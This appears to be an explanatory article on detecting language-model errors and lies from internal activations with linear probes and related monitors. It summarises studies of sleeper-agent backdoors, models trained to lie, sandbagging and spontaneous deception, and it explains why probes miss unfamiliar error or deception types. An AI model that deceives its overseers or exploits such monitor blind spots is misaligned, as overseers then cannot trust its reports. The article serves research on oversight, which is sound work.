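# Detecting unfamiliar errors in language-model activations: the recall limits of probes and the unsupervised alternatives

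## Errors, activations and probes

Activation-based error detection methods judge whether a language model has made a mistake by examining its activations, the numbers it computes internally, rather than its output text. The usual tool is a linear probe, a small classifier that researchers train on examples already labeled as correct or mistaken. A probe adds almost no computation to running the model, and it often does well on the kinds of mistakes in its training examples. Detecting kinds of mistakes for which nobody has collected examples is a separate problem, and some methods for it use no error labels.

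Researchers look inside models because wrong answers tend to read just like right ones. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave small language models chains of arithmetic steps in which they had replaced an earlier answer with a wrong one, without telling the models. The four variants without extended reasoning wrote 258 answers each, none of which contained hedging, although even on untampered problems the models were right less than a third of the time. Asking for a confidence score helped little, because the scores bunched at the two ends of the scale and answers at the confident end were wrong about as often as those at the doubtful end.

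### From text to activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The transformer is the standard architecture for large language models (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2025). It turns each token into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers to predict the next token. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), for instance, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

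Each layer has two parts. Attention brings information from earlier tokens into the current one, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network, then transforms each token's vector on its own. Both parts add their output to the vector and leave the rest of it in place:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output of layer ℓ + MLP output of layer ℓ

Applying the equation layer by layer from the bottom shows that the vector at any layer is the token's starting vector plus everything the layers up to that point have added. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the vector as this sum in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, leaving aside some rescaling between layers. The running sum is the residual stream, and its value at one layer for one token is an activation.

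An answer of 100 tokens from a 32-layer model therefore yields 3,200 activations, but a detector takes a single vector of fixed length, so researchers have to choose which activations to use. They commonly choose the layer by training a probe at every layer and keeping the one that does best on validation data. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, did this for four models on ten datasets, and middle to later layers usually did best.

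Many researchers probe the last token because attention reaches only backwards, so only the last position's activation can draw on the whole input. An experiment by Goel and colleagues shows this effect. At layer 0, before any attention, a probe on the last token did no better than chance at telling a corrupted chain from a clean one. After one layer, most of the eventual signal was present.

Reading a token other than the last often works better. Orgad and colleagues also read the activation at the "exact answer" token, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For one 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics questions, this raised the detector's AUROC from 0.74 to 0.92, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Finding the answer token takes a second model call. The method also assumes that the error is in the answer, but with an unforeseen kind of error,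 nobody can say in advance which token to read.

Pooling avoids the choice by averaging the activations of all tokens. Goel and colleagues tried both options and found differences of at most 0.005 in AUROC, with neither ahead on every model. Averaging may do worse where an error affects the activations of only one token among hundreds. A detector can also combine layers. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studies a model that runs its stack of layers four times. The paper averages activations across tokens, then joins three layers from each pass into one vector of 24,576 numbers.

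### The linear probe

Given an activation h, a linear probe computes

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here w is a list of weights, one for each coordinate of h, and w·h is the weighted sum of the coordinates. The constant b is added to this sum, and the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps the total z to a number p between 0 and 1. This p is the probe's estimate of the probability that the activation belongs to an error.

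Logistic regression finds w and b from labelled activations, with y = 1 for an error and y = 0 for an error-free case. The loss is −log p for each error and −log(1 − p) for each error-free case, so a confident wrong estimate produces a large loss. Training lowers the average loss in small steps, in which each example moves w in proportion to (y − p)h. An error with a low p moves w towards its activation, an error-free case with a high p moves w away from its activation, and examples that already score well hardly move it. A type of error with no labelled examples does not affect w, so its score depends on where its activations happen to lie relative to a direction that other errors have fixed.

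With 4,096 weights and a few hundred examples, a probe can usually separate its training data under any labels, even random ones, so only its accuracy on held-out examples is informative. Barez and colleagues describe a further check, the control task, in which researchers train the same kind of probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from that of the probe trained on the real labels. Passing this check shows only that the information is present in the activation. Later layers may not use it, and the probe may track something that merely correlates with the property of interest, as word frequency does with part of speech.

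Still, activations can contain the correct answer when the model's output is wrong. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, had a 2-billion-parameter model add three-digit numbers and read its activations at the equals sign, just before the answer. Simple probes recovered the first digit of the correct sum with over 90% accuracy on a set of problems, half of which the model got wrong. A probe that rounded a single weighted sum of the activations to the nearest digit failed, apparently because the model arranges digits in something like a circle, but a probe with a separate weight vector for each digit worked. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe on the final layer recovered the right candidate in 74% of trials where the model had picked the wrong one, 37 times the rate of chance.

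A probe's advantage over methods based on the model's output varies widely by task. In tests by Orgad and colleagues, the best method based on one model's token probabilities reached an AUROC of 0.79 on trivia questions, compared with 0.83 for the probe. On a test of gender stereotypes in resolving pronouns, the best method based on the same model's outputs reached 0.63, compared with 0.93 for the probe.

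Unlike probes, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained without labels. Its encoder converts an activation into a much longer list of feature values, nearly all zero, and its decoder reconstructs the activation from the few nonzero values. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total size of the feature values, which keeps most of them at zero. Researchers hope that individual features match things a person can name. People or other models infer these names from the texts on which a feature is most active.

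### Recall, false alarms and AUROC

A probe gives a score, and an alarm needs a threshold. Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, and the detector flags every answer whose score passes some threshold. The counts (invented for illustration) might be these:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Correct answers | 45 | 855 | 900 |

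Recall is the share of errors that the detector flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of error-free cases that it flags, 45 out of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are errors, 80 out of 125, or 64%.

Recall and FPR do not depend on how common errors are, as *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes, because each is calculated from only one row of the table. Precision uses both rows, so it falls when errors are rarer. If 100 of 10,000 answers are errors, the same detector still catches 80 of them, but it also flags 5% of the 9,900 correct answers. Those 495 false alarms bring precision down to 14%. Many experiments use balanced sets, half errors and half correct answers, on which precision is far higher than it would be in use.

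Lowering the threshold raises both recall and FPR. Goel and colleagues compute several thresholds for the same probe, including one that maximises recall minus FPR and one that only 1% of clean examples exceed.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a choice of threshold. The curve plots recall against FPR at every threshold, and the area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen error scores higher than a randomly chosen error-free case. For example, if three errors score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three error-free cases score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the error scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) gives a short proof that the area equals this probability. Recall at a threshold t is the probability that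 a random error scores above t, and the area is the average recall over thresholds set at the scores of random error-free cases.

AUROC does not depend on a threshold, so a probe can have perfect AUROC and zero recall. If every error of some new kind scores 0.3 and every correct answer scores 0.1, the probe ranks them perfectly, but a threshold of 0.5 flags none of the errors.

### Known types, novel types and discovery

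Detecting a known type of error means finding more instances of a failure that has labelled examples in the training data. In one clear case, Sun and colleagues trained detectors on addition problems that a model had got right and wrong, then tested them on other problems of the same kind. One version uses two probes, one to predict the digit the model is about to write and the other to predict the correct digit, and flags an error when they disagree. Most versions were right more than 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

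An error type is novel if the training data contain no labelled examples of it. Goel and colleagues tested whether a probe could detect such errors. Their corrupted chains contained five types of error: a result off by one, a wrong operator, a wrong unit, a result ten times too large, and a percentage taken from the wrong base. They trained the probe on four types and tested it on the fifth, leaving out each type in turn. AUROC on the omitted type stayed above 0.91 for every model.

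This test is about as favourable to the probe as such a test can be. All five error types put a wrong value into the same place in the same templated problems, so the probe was tested only on a new variety of wrong number. Success makes it less likely that the probe had memorised surface marks of each type, but it is weak evidence about failures that have nothing to do with numbers.

Overall figures can hide the difference between the two tasks. Suppose 90 of the 100 wrong answers in the table above are of a known type and 10 are of a novel type, and the detector flags 78 of the known errors and 2 of the novel ones. Overall recall is 80%, but recall on the novel type is 20%.

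Discovering an error type means grouping the flagged cases and stating what the members of a group have in common. Suppose nobody had listed the percentage error beforehand, and a monitor returned several hundred suspect chains. Discovering the error would mean noticing that one cluster uses 100 − p wherever the problem calls for p, and describing the mistake well enough that somebody could look for more cases. A detector may flag every one of these chains without grouping them or describing the error.

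### Wrong, unusual and harmful

An output is wrong if it fails some standard of correctness. An activation is unusual if it lies far from those the model normally produces, and an anomaly score measures this distance. A behaviour is harmful if it damages somebody's interests. These properties can occur separately. For example, a correct answer to a question in a rare dialect may well come with unusual activations, accurate instructions for making a poison are harmful, and an arithmetic mistake in a practice problem harms nobody.

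Readers often take an experiment that measured one of these properties as evidence about another. The probes of Goel and colleagues detected chains corrupted by a planted wrong number in the input, with an AUROC of at least 0.98 in all five models. A reader might summarize this as "probes detect errors", but the same probes, at the same layer, could not pick out the corrupted chains in which the planted number spoiled an answer that the model otherwise got right. Their AUROC on that task was between 0.47 and 0.53, which is chance.

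The second finding is less certain than the first because the near-chance figures rest on few cases. An answer could count as spoiled only if the model had solved the clean version of the problem, and the models solved between 13% and 31% of those. Still, the gap is too wide for the small sample alone to explain, and it is consistent with the finding that the signal appears after a single layer, long before the model has worked out an answer.

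The same difficulty arises in detecting harm. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agents", models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt and then follow a hidden harmful policy. The detector was a single direction in the model's activations. To find it, MacDiarmid and colleagues took the average activation on prompts in which the assistant answers "yes" to a question such as whether it is doing something dangerous, and subtracted the average on prompts in which it answers "no". The detector picked out triggered inputs with an AUROC above 0.99, although its training prompts contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggested that triggered and ordinary inputs formed two clusters so far apart that many directions would have separated them. If so, the score reflects how unusual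 the triggered state was at least as much as any internal marker of danger, and the detector could have missed a harmful behaviour that left the activations closer to normal.

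## How a linear probe scores an error it was not trained on

A linear probe can miss an error because the error moves the activations in a direction to which the probe gives no weight. The size of the movement then makes no difference to the probe's score. A few lines of algebra show this for idealised data, and they also explain much of what researchers have found when they trained a probe on one kind of error and tested it on another.

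### Shifts at right angles to the weights

Suppose that error-free activations have the mean m and that a new type of error has the mean m + v. The vector v is the shift that comes with this type of error. Before the sigmoid, the probe's score is w·h + b, so its average is w·m + b on error-free cases and w·m + w·v + b on the errors. The difference between the two averages is

w·v = |w| |v| cos θ

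where θ is the angle between the shift and the weights. If the angle is a right angle, cos θ is zero and the average score stays where it was, however long v is. The sigmoid does not help, because it preserves the order of the scores.

Even when correct answers and errors have the same average score, the probe can still detect some errors if their scores are more widely spread, because more of them cross the threshold. But if both groups' scores are Gaussian (bell-shaped) with the same spread, the two distributions are identical. AUROC is then exactly 0.5 and recall equals the FPR, so a detector that flags 5% of correct answers also flags 5% of the errors.

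### How training sets the weights

Now suppose that the known errors and the error-free cases both have Gaussian activations with the same covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each coordinate varies and how each pair varies together. The density of a Gaussian with mean m at the point h is proportional to

exp(−½ (h − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − m))

Take the logarithm of the ratio between the error density and the error-free density. The terms that are quadratic in h cancel, because Σ is the same in both, which leaves

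log ratio = dᵀ Σ⁻¹ h + constant

where d is the mean of the known errors minus the mean of the error-free cases. How common errors are only changes the constant. The probability of an error is therefore sigmoid(w·h + b) with w = Σ⁻¹d, and logistic regression approaches these weights as the data grow. A penalty on large weights, which most researchers add, changes them somewhat. The shift v of a novel error type appears nowhere in the formula.

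The factor Σ⁻¹ can make a probe score a novel error lower than a typical correct answer. Suppose two coordinates have unit variance and a correlation of 0.5, and known errors raise only the first coordinate, by 2. The formula gives weights of 2.67 and −1.33. The second weight is negative, even though known errors never move that coordinate, because subtracting it cancels some of the noise in the first and so improves detection of known errors. But a novel error that raises only the second coordinate by 2 lowers the score, which gives an AUROC of about 0.21. At a 5% FPR, the probe flags 0.3% of such errors, while a random alarm would flag 5%.

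### A worked example

As a simple example, suppose activations have three coordinates, each with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, and error-free activations have their mean at the origin. Known errors shift the mean by (2, 0, 0), so w points along the first coordinate and the probe's score depends only on that coordinate. A threshold of 1.645 gives an FPR of 5%, because a standard Gaussian exceeds 1.645 in 5% of cases.

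Known errors have a first coordinate centred on 2, and about 64% of them pass the threshold. A new type of error that shifts the mean by (0.2, 2, 0) is just as far from normal (a distance of 2.01). But its first coordinate is centred on 0.2, so only about 7% of its cases pass. A probe trained on this type would have caught 64% of those cases.

One remedy is to label examples of the novel error type and train on equal numbers of novel and familiar errors. The weights then point along the average of the two shifts, (1.1, 1, 0). The table also includes an error type that neither probe was trained on, which shifts the mean by (0, 0, 2).

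| Shift of the error type | Probe trained on (2, 0, 0): recall at 5% FPR | AUROC | Probe trained on both types: recall at 5% FPR | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0) | 64% | 0.92 | 43% | 0.85 |
| (0.2, 2, 0) | 7% | 0.56 | 44% | 0.85 |
| (0, 0, 2) | 5% | 0.50 | 5% | 0.50 |

Broader training raises recall on the second type from 7% to 44%, at some cost to the first. It does nothing for the third.

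Real activations have thousands of coordinates. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 1/√4,096, or 1/64, in size, and it can be positive or negative. At a cosine of +1/64, a shift of 2 noise units raises recall from 5% to only 5.3%. The shift would have to be about 105 units long for the probe to detect half the errors.

This overstates the problem, because activations do not spread evenly over their coordinates. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) estimate that their data has an effective dimensionality below 100, in a space of 8,192 dimensions. Random directions in 100 dimensions have cosines of about 1/10, the same as the cosine between the known and novel shifts in the example.

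Error types with similar causes, such as the arithmetic corruptions of Goel and colleagues, should also be far better aligned than random ones. A probe can detect a very large shift unless the shift is almost exactly perpendicular to the probe's direction. At a cosine of 0.1, a shift of 30 noise units gives 91% recall. A very large shift may have helped the sleeper-agent detector.

### Shortcuts in the training data

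The vector d is the difference between two groups of training examples, whatever causes that difference. If wrong answers in the training data also tend to be longer, d includes a component for length, which affects the probe's score. The probe then gives a novel error a lower score when the answer is short, and gives a correct answer a higher score when it is long.

Length is a correlate that researchers can check. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) trained probes to find responses containing claims that the supplied documents don't support. The probes read the activations of a separate "observer" model as it processes the documents, question and response, so they work on text from any model. Ranking the responses by length alone gave an AUROC of 0.664. When they compared only responses of similar length, their best probe's AUROC fell from 0.894 to 0.881, so length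 explained little of its performance. They did not isolate other correlates.

Chance patterns in the training sample can enter the weights in the same way. With default settings, a probe on all coordinates of the largest observer model reached an AUROC of 0.9995 on its 15,090 training responses and 0.801 on the test set. Restricting it to the 512 directions of greatest variance raised the test AUROC to 0.894, and a stronger penalty on large weights did about as well. These fixes help with new examples of the same kind, but they cannot remove a correlation that holds throughout the training data, because an ordinary held-out set contains it too.

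Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studied a case where the correlation is perfect. The prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report the bit truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. On ally trials, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe trained on those trials to recover the truth is identical to one trained to recover the prescribed answer. On rival trials, the two are always opposite, so the probe's AUROC for the true bit and its AUROC for the prescribed answer must add up to 1.

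Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train a 9-billion-parameter model until it answered falsely on every rival trial in the test. At the final layer, the ally-trained probe had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on those trials, averaged over three training runs. A probe trained on both ally and rival trials scored 1.000 on the same activations. The activations therefore contained the true bit, although the probe may have recovered a copy of it from the prompt. The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, including labelled rival trials, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain comes from breaking the correlation.

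A related test by Jayabahu is more worrying for error types without labels. Two probes on an 8-billion-parameter model, one from the prompt under test and the other from a reference prompt, were both perfectly accurate on held-out ally trials. On the same rival trials, their AUROCs were 0.080 and 0.986. Perfect accuracy on ally trials therefore did not predict performance on rival trials, and only labelled rival trials could show which probe to trust.

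### Probes that fail on other tasks

Azaria and Mitchell reported in 2023 that a truth probe trained on statements about some subjects could judge whether statements about another were true. According to *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), Levinstein and Herrmann then found that these probes failed when the statements contained a negation, with accuracy dropping by roughly 20%.

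In 2024, Orgad and colleagues extended the test to the model's own answers. They trained a probe on each of their ten datasets and tested it on the other nine. Most of the AUROCs were above 0.5, but the probes generally did little better than a simple method based on the model's output probabilities, so the scores were weak evidence of a common signal of truth. The probes beat that method mainly when the training and test tasks needed similar skills, such as two kinds of factual recall or two kinds of common-sense reasoning. Some results had no evident explanation. For example, probes transferred better from trivia to mathematics than from mathematics to trivia.

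Even these results overstate how well the probes would detect unlabelled errors. Orgad and colleagues chose the layer and token that worked best on the target dataset, which requires labels from that dataset. They also counted an AUROC of 0.3 as 0.7, reasoning that a reversed signal is still a signal. That is reasonable for studying what activations contain, but an operator facing an unknown error type cannot know that the score needs reversing.

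In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) looked for the geometric cause of poor transfer between tasks. They used three models of up to 8 billion parameters and seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and arithmetic. For each dataset, they trained a logistic-regression probe to separate correct answers from wrong ones, then compared the probes' weight vectors. Most pairs had a cosine similarity below 0.5. The exceptions were pairs such as TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two sets of general-knowledge questions, whose probes had a cosine similarity above 0.7 and transferred well between the two datasets.

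A second version of the probes used a penalty that sets most weights to zero. For most pairs of tasks, the probes shared fewer than 15% of the coordinates that still had nonzero weights. A possible reason is that the activations, when plotted, clustered by task, and the difference between right and wrong answers was small compared with the distance between clusters.

Azizian and colleagues found that training probes on more tasks did not fix their failure on unfamiliar ones. When they trained on six datasets and tested on the seventh, performance still dropped substantially, whichever dataset was held out. A more flexible detector with 16 small neural networks did no better. They then used labels from the seventh task to fit a new probe, but required it to be a weighted sum of the other six probes. It still fell short of a probe trained freely on the target task, so for these tasks the missing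 direction lay outside the span of the existing probes.

They also measured alarm rates, but they treated correct answers as the "positive" cases, the reverse of the usual convention for error detection. With default thresholds on an unseen task, the probes accepted 34% of wrong answers and 52% of correct ones on average. As error detectors, they therefore had a recall of 66% at an FPR of 48%. Flagging answers at random with the same FPR would give a recall of 48%. On roughly the worst fifth of tasks, the probes accepted at least 69% of wrong answers, so recall was at most 31%.

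### What broad training recovers

The Geometries paper concludes that a model has several separate "geometries of truth". Ying and colleagues object that a probe's failure to transfer to other kinds of data does not prove this. The probe may combine a direction shared across many kinds of data with directions specific to its training data, and the specific ones may make it less accurate on other kinds. In that case, the shared direction would exist even though the probe did not isolate it.

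Five datasets contain true and false statements, one each for definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. The ethics set has 4,000 statements and the others have about 1,200 each. Another dataset contains sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its original answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. In an "expectation-inverted" dataset, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and a true statement counts as the lie because it goes against what the user asked for. The main experiments used layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

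Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on the kind of data it was trained on. Probes for the five truth types also worked on each other's statements. For example, the probe trained on definitions scored 0.99 on empirical facts. But these probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies. In the other direction, the probe trained on expectation-inverted lies did worst, scoring about 0.28 on the five truth types.

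A score of 0.28 is worse than guessing, which may be because the statements labelled as lies in the expectation-inverted data are true. A probe that learned to detect literal truth from those labels would give high scores to true statements in any dataset, much as Jayabahu's probe followed the prescribed answer. Here too, an operator without labels could not tell a reversed detector from a working one.

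A single probe trained on all the datasets together scored high on all of them, about as well as the best separate probes. So the shared direction does exist, and a low score in a transfer test does not rule it out. This is the best evidence for the opposing case, and earlier work also supports it. According to Ying and colleagues, Liu and colleagues found in 2024 that probes trained on one dataset lost about 25% in accuracy on others, while probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred robustly.

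The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Ying and colleagues trained their joint probe on labelled examples of every type they tested, as in the worked example, whereas Azizian and colleagues left the target task out of training. Ying and colleagues also mostly tested statements written for the purpose, many of them about simple, widely known facts, while Azizian and colleagues tested the model's own mistakes. A model can have a clear internal signal that "Berlin is the capital of France" is false and no comparable signal when it gets a sum wrong.

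The spectrum paper also shows the orthogonal case in a real model. Ying and colleagues first found several directions that worked on all domains and removed them from the activations. New probes trained on what remained were still accurate on their own domain but close to chance on every other. A detector that relied on one of these domain-specific directions would pass validation on its own domain and miss nearly all errors in the others.

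Its authors have a better measure of alignment as well. The ordinary cosine treats all 8,192 coordinates alike, including thousands along which activations barely vary. Between definitions and empirical facts it was near zero, despite the 0.99 transfer. Ying and colleagues weighted the comparison by the covariance Σ of the test data instead:

cosine = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ × w₂ᵀΣw₂)

Across pairs of datasets, this quantity accounted for 98% of the variance in transfer AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. So the low cosines that Azizian and colleagues report are, by themselves, weak evidence that the tasks have nothing in common. Their tests on unseen tasks are better evidence on that question.

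The Gaussian model suggests why the weighted cosine works. If a probe trained on the novel errors would separate them from correct answers by D noise units, an existing probe separates them by D times the weighted cosine, provided Σ is the covariance within each class. Calculating the cosine requires w₂, the weights of a probe trained on the novel type, and therefore labels for that type, which are missing. The cosine can explain afterwards why a probe failed to transfer, or help choose among known types, but it cannot establish in advance that a probe will detect an error nobody has labelled. Ying and colleagues warn that new kinds of deception may get past even broadly trained detectors, and later experiments on deception test that warning directly.

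Further training can also change a model's alignment. Probes for four of the truth types detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the 70-billion-parameter base model, but 0.62 in the chat version.

### Transfer within one kind of error

Stronger transfer results come from hallucinations in summaries. O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Direction of Truth*, had a language model add a made-up detail to summaries of news articles, then trained a probe on an observer model's activations at the final full stop. With Gemma-2-9B as the observer, the probe's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.99 on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail and 0.97 on BBC articles. A probe trained on one source scored almost as well on the other, while a detector based on word overlap fell from 0.78 to 0.42.

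The two news sets differed in the source of the articles and the style of the summaries. The errors in both were fabricated details written to the same instructions, and O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that such synthetic errors may carry artefacts that a probe can exploit. Their other dataset consists of stories with logical contradictions, such as a bald character going for a haircut. With the same observer model, a probe trained on labelled contradictions reached an F1 of only 0.75 on these stories. The transfer test did not include them, so the paper has no estimate of how a probe trained only on fabricated details would score a contradiction.

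The direction may also track something besides hallucination. When O'Neill and colleagues applied a probe to a large collection of unrelated text, repetitive passages scored lowest. Pushing a model's activations along the direction while it wrote summaries raised hallucinations to 86% and cut repetition below 5%. Pushing the other way left hallucinations at 35% and produced repetition in 84% of summaries. The probe may partly measure how much a text departs from what came before. If so, it would detect invented details well but would be poor at detecting errors made by copying the wrong sentence.

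Rathmayr and colleagues trained four probes on errors marked by human annotators, then tested them on unfamiliar data from a second benchmark, HaluEval. The probes' AUROC ranged from 0.837 to 0.943 on question answering, 0.682 to 0.804 on dialogue and 0.643 to 0.704 on summarisation. The training data contained no dialogue, which may explain the drop there. But the training data did contain summaries, and the probes' AUROC still fell by 0.10 to 0.17 on the new ones. A probe may therefore score an unfamiliar error differently from the errors it was trained on, even when the task is the same.

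Probes that screen users' requests have a similar problem. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), on detecting attempts at cyber misuse, reports that robustness to changed inputs remains difficult for both probes and language models used as classifiers. Replacing the probe with a larger detector therefore may not solve the problem.

### Testing the mechanism instead of the error

Another approach is to choose activations for their role in producing the answer. An ordinary probe can use any coordinate that happens to separate right from wrong answers in training. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) argues that coordinates the model uses to compute the answer should remain informative when the inputs change.

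In one of Huang and colleagues' tasks, the model reads a sentence about two people and is asked who received something. To answer, it must work out whether the right name came first or second, and earlier research had located the activations that encode this position. Huang and colleagues copy those activations from a test input into the model's runs on several other inputs that it is known to answer correctly, a method they call counterfactual simulation. If the model has encoded a usable position, its answers to the other inputs should change to the names in that position. The more reliably they do, the higher the method rates the chance that the original answer is correct.

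They compared this with a probe on the last token of the prompt, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The AUROCs below are for familiar inputs and for inputs with an irrelevant change that lowered the model's accuracy.

| Task and change | Last-token probe: familiar | Changed | Counterfactual simulation: familiar | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a price within a range? (new currency format) | 0.955 | 0.627 | 0.907 | 0.856 |
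| Which person received it? (names in another language) | 0.822 | 0.607 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| Multiple-choice exam (distracting text) | 0.804 | 0.694 | 0.785 | 0.810 |
| Withholding knowledge of Harry Potter (reworded prompt) | 0.940 | 0.648 | 0.919 | 0.772 |

The probe often did better on familiar inputs but always did worse on changed ones. Counterfactual simulation performed best in eight of the ten changes. Training an ordinary probe on the causal activations helped less consistently. Its score on the price task fell from 0.955 to 0.693, so a probe can still fit the wrong boundary even when it uses the causal activations.

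When Ying and colleagues pushed a smaller model's activations along truth directions specific to one domain, the model usually became slightly better at preferring correct answers to wrong ones. Pushing along the direction shared by all domains made it slightly worse. A direction can therefore separate true from false statements across many domains even if the model doesn't use it to answer questions.

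Counterfactual simulation is attractive for unlabelled errors mainly because it needs no wrong answers, only correct ones and a known mechanism. A new kind of error should lower the score if it disrupts that mechanism, whatever direction it moves the activations in. Huang and colleagues did not test this, since they changed the inputs and did not sort the resulting errors by kind. The method also requires several extra runs of the model for each answer, and researchers must first work out how the model solves the task. On the exam questions, which range from law to abstract algebra, they know only part of the mechanism, and on familiar inputs the model's own confidence was the better guide, at 0.810 against 0.785.

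## Deception probes on unfamiliar kinds of deception

A deception probe should flag a model that states something it believes to be false, but not one that is honestly mistaken. A lie can differ from the training examples in its type, such as an omission instead of an invented fact, or in what led the model to lie. The model may also have no belief that contradicts its statement. Ying and colleagues' truth probes did little better than chance on sycophantic lies. Probes trained specifically on deception do better, but their recall still varies widely.

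### Training on paired instructions

The usual starting point is *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025) by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), each training fact appears twice, once after an instruction to "pretend you are an honest person" and once after the same instruction with "deceptive" in place of "honest". Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues supply the response, for example a sentence about the blue whale, so it is identical in both cases. They then train a logistic regression on the activations to predict which instruction the model received.

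The method leaves out the last five tokens of each response. For example, the probe gets the activations for "The blue whale is the" but not for the words that make the sentence true or false, so it has to rely on the effect of the instruction. To score a new response, the method averages the probe's scores over its tokens.

The model tells no lies of its own during this training, but the probe still reached AUROCs above 0.96 on tests of behavior such as concealing insider trading and deliberately underperforming on safety evaluations. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also reported recall of at least 96% at a 1% false positive rate.

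Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work for *Did you lie?* and found that the released code set the threshold incorrectly. The code used the 99th percentile of individual token scores in ordinary responses, although the probe judges a whole response by its average token score. When they chose a threshold that only 1% of ordinary responses exceeded, recall fell to 73.2%. The correction did not affect the AUROCs.

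### Matching the probe to the type of deception

Natarajan and colleagues tested the original pair of instructions on ten datasets of honest and deceptive responses, using the 9-billion-parameter model Gemma 2. The AUROC averaged 0.689 but was 0.374, worse than guessing, on one dataset from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict facts they otherwise state correctly.

One of their examples suggests a reason. The model plays a Boeing spokesperson who must protect the company's reputation, and an airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes. The model answers truthfully, but the probe flags the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suspect that the probe treats honesty as deceptive when the assigned role calls for a lie.

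They then trained about 2,000 probes, varying the instructions, training facts, layers and tokens. The choice of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, and none of the other three choices for more than 3%. They therefore wrote a separate pair of instructions for each of 16 types of deception, including evasion, bluffing, concealment and forgery. Using the best type-specific probe for each dataset raised the mean AUROC by 0.108, to 0.797. Using the best single probe for all ten datasets instead raised it by only 0.032.

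The gain of 0.108 is an upper limit, because Natarajan and colleagues used each dataset's labels to pick its best probe. Picking the highest of 16 scores also favors probes that scored well by chance. To check this, they split each dataset in half and picked the best probe on one half. The same probe was best on the other half in 45% of trials, compared with 6% expected by chance, so the differences between probes are partly real. They also generated new test data for each of the 16 types. The matching probe beat the original probe on 12 types but ranked among the top three on only eight.

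Natarajan and colleagues conclude that an organisation should decide which kinds of deception threaten it, write instructions for those kinds and test the probes on similar scenarios. They accept lower recall on other kinds. This is sensible advice for a company with a specific worry, such as a model that conceals its abilities, but it doesn't cover novel kinds of deception, which the organisation can't list in advance.

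Running all 16 probes together would not solve this problem. If each had an FPR of 1% and their false positives were independent, together they would flag about 15% of honest responses. The probes would detect a seventeenth type of deception only if it resembled one of the 16. The probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies gave scores that correlated at 0.84 or more, so any one of them might detect the other five types. The probe for counterfeits was not part of any such group.

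### Instructed and spontaneous deception

When models are in use, the lies that matter most are the ones they were not asked to tell. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) studied whether probes transfer between instructed and spontaneous deception in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. In the instructed setting, the prompt told the model to answer honestly or to deceive. In the spontaneous setting, the prompt only gave it a reason to deceive. For example, the model compiles a factory's safety log, and reporting that a faulty machine guard injured a worker would lead to heavy fines. Another language model judged whether each response was deceptive.

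The ranges below cover three random seeds.

| Training deception | Test deception | Recall | FPR | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 100% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 100% | 4% | 1.00 |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 88–96% | 4–5% | 0.98 |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 79–87% | 2–5% | 0.92 |

Training on instructed deception lowered recall on spontaneous deception by about nine percentage points, but training on spontaneous deception did not lower recall on instructed deception. Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, so a probe that can detect it also detects the more obvious kind. Another possible reason is that the instruction itself separates the two classes in the instructed data, so a probe can learn to recognise the instruction, which is absent when the model deceives spontaneously.

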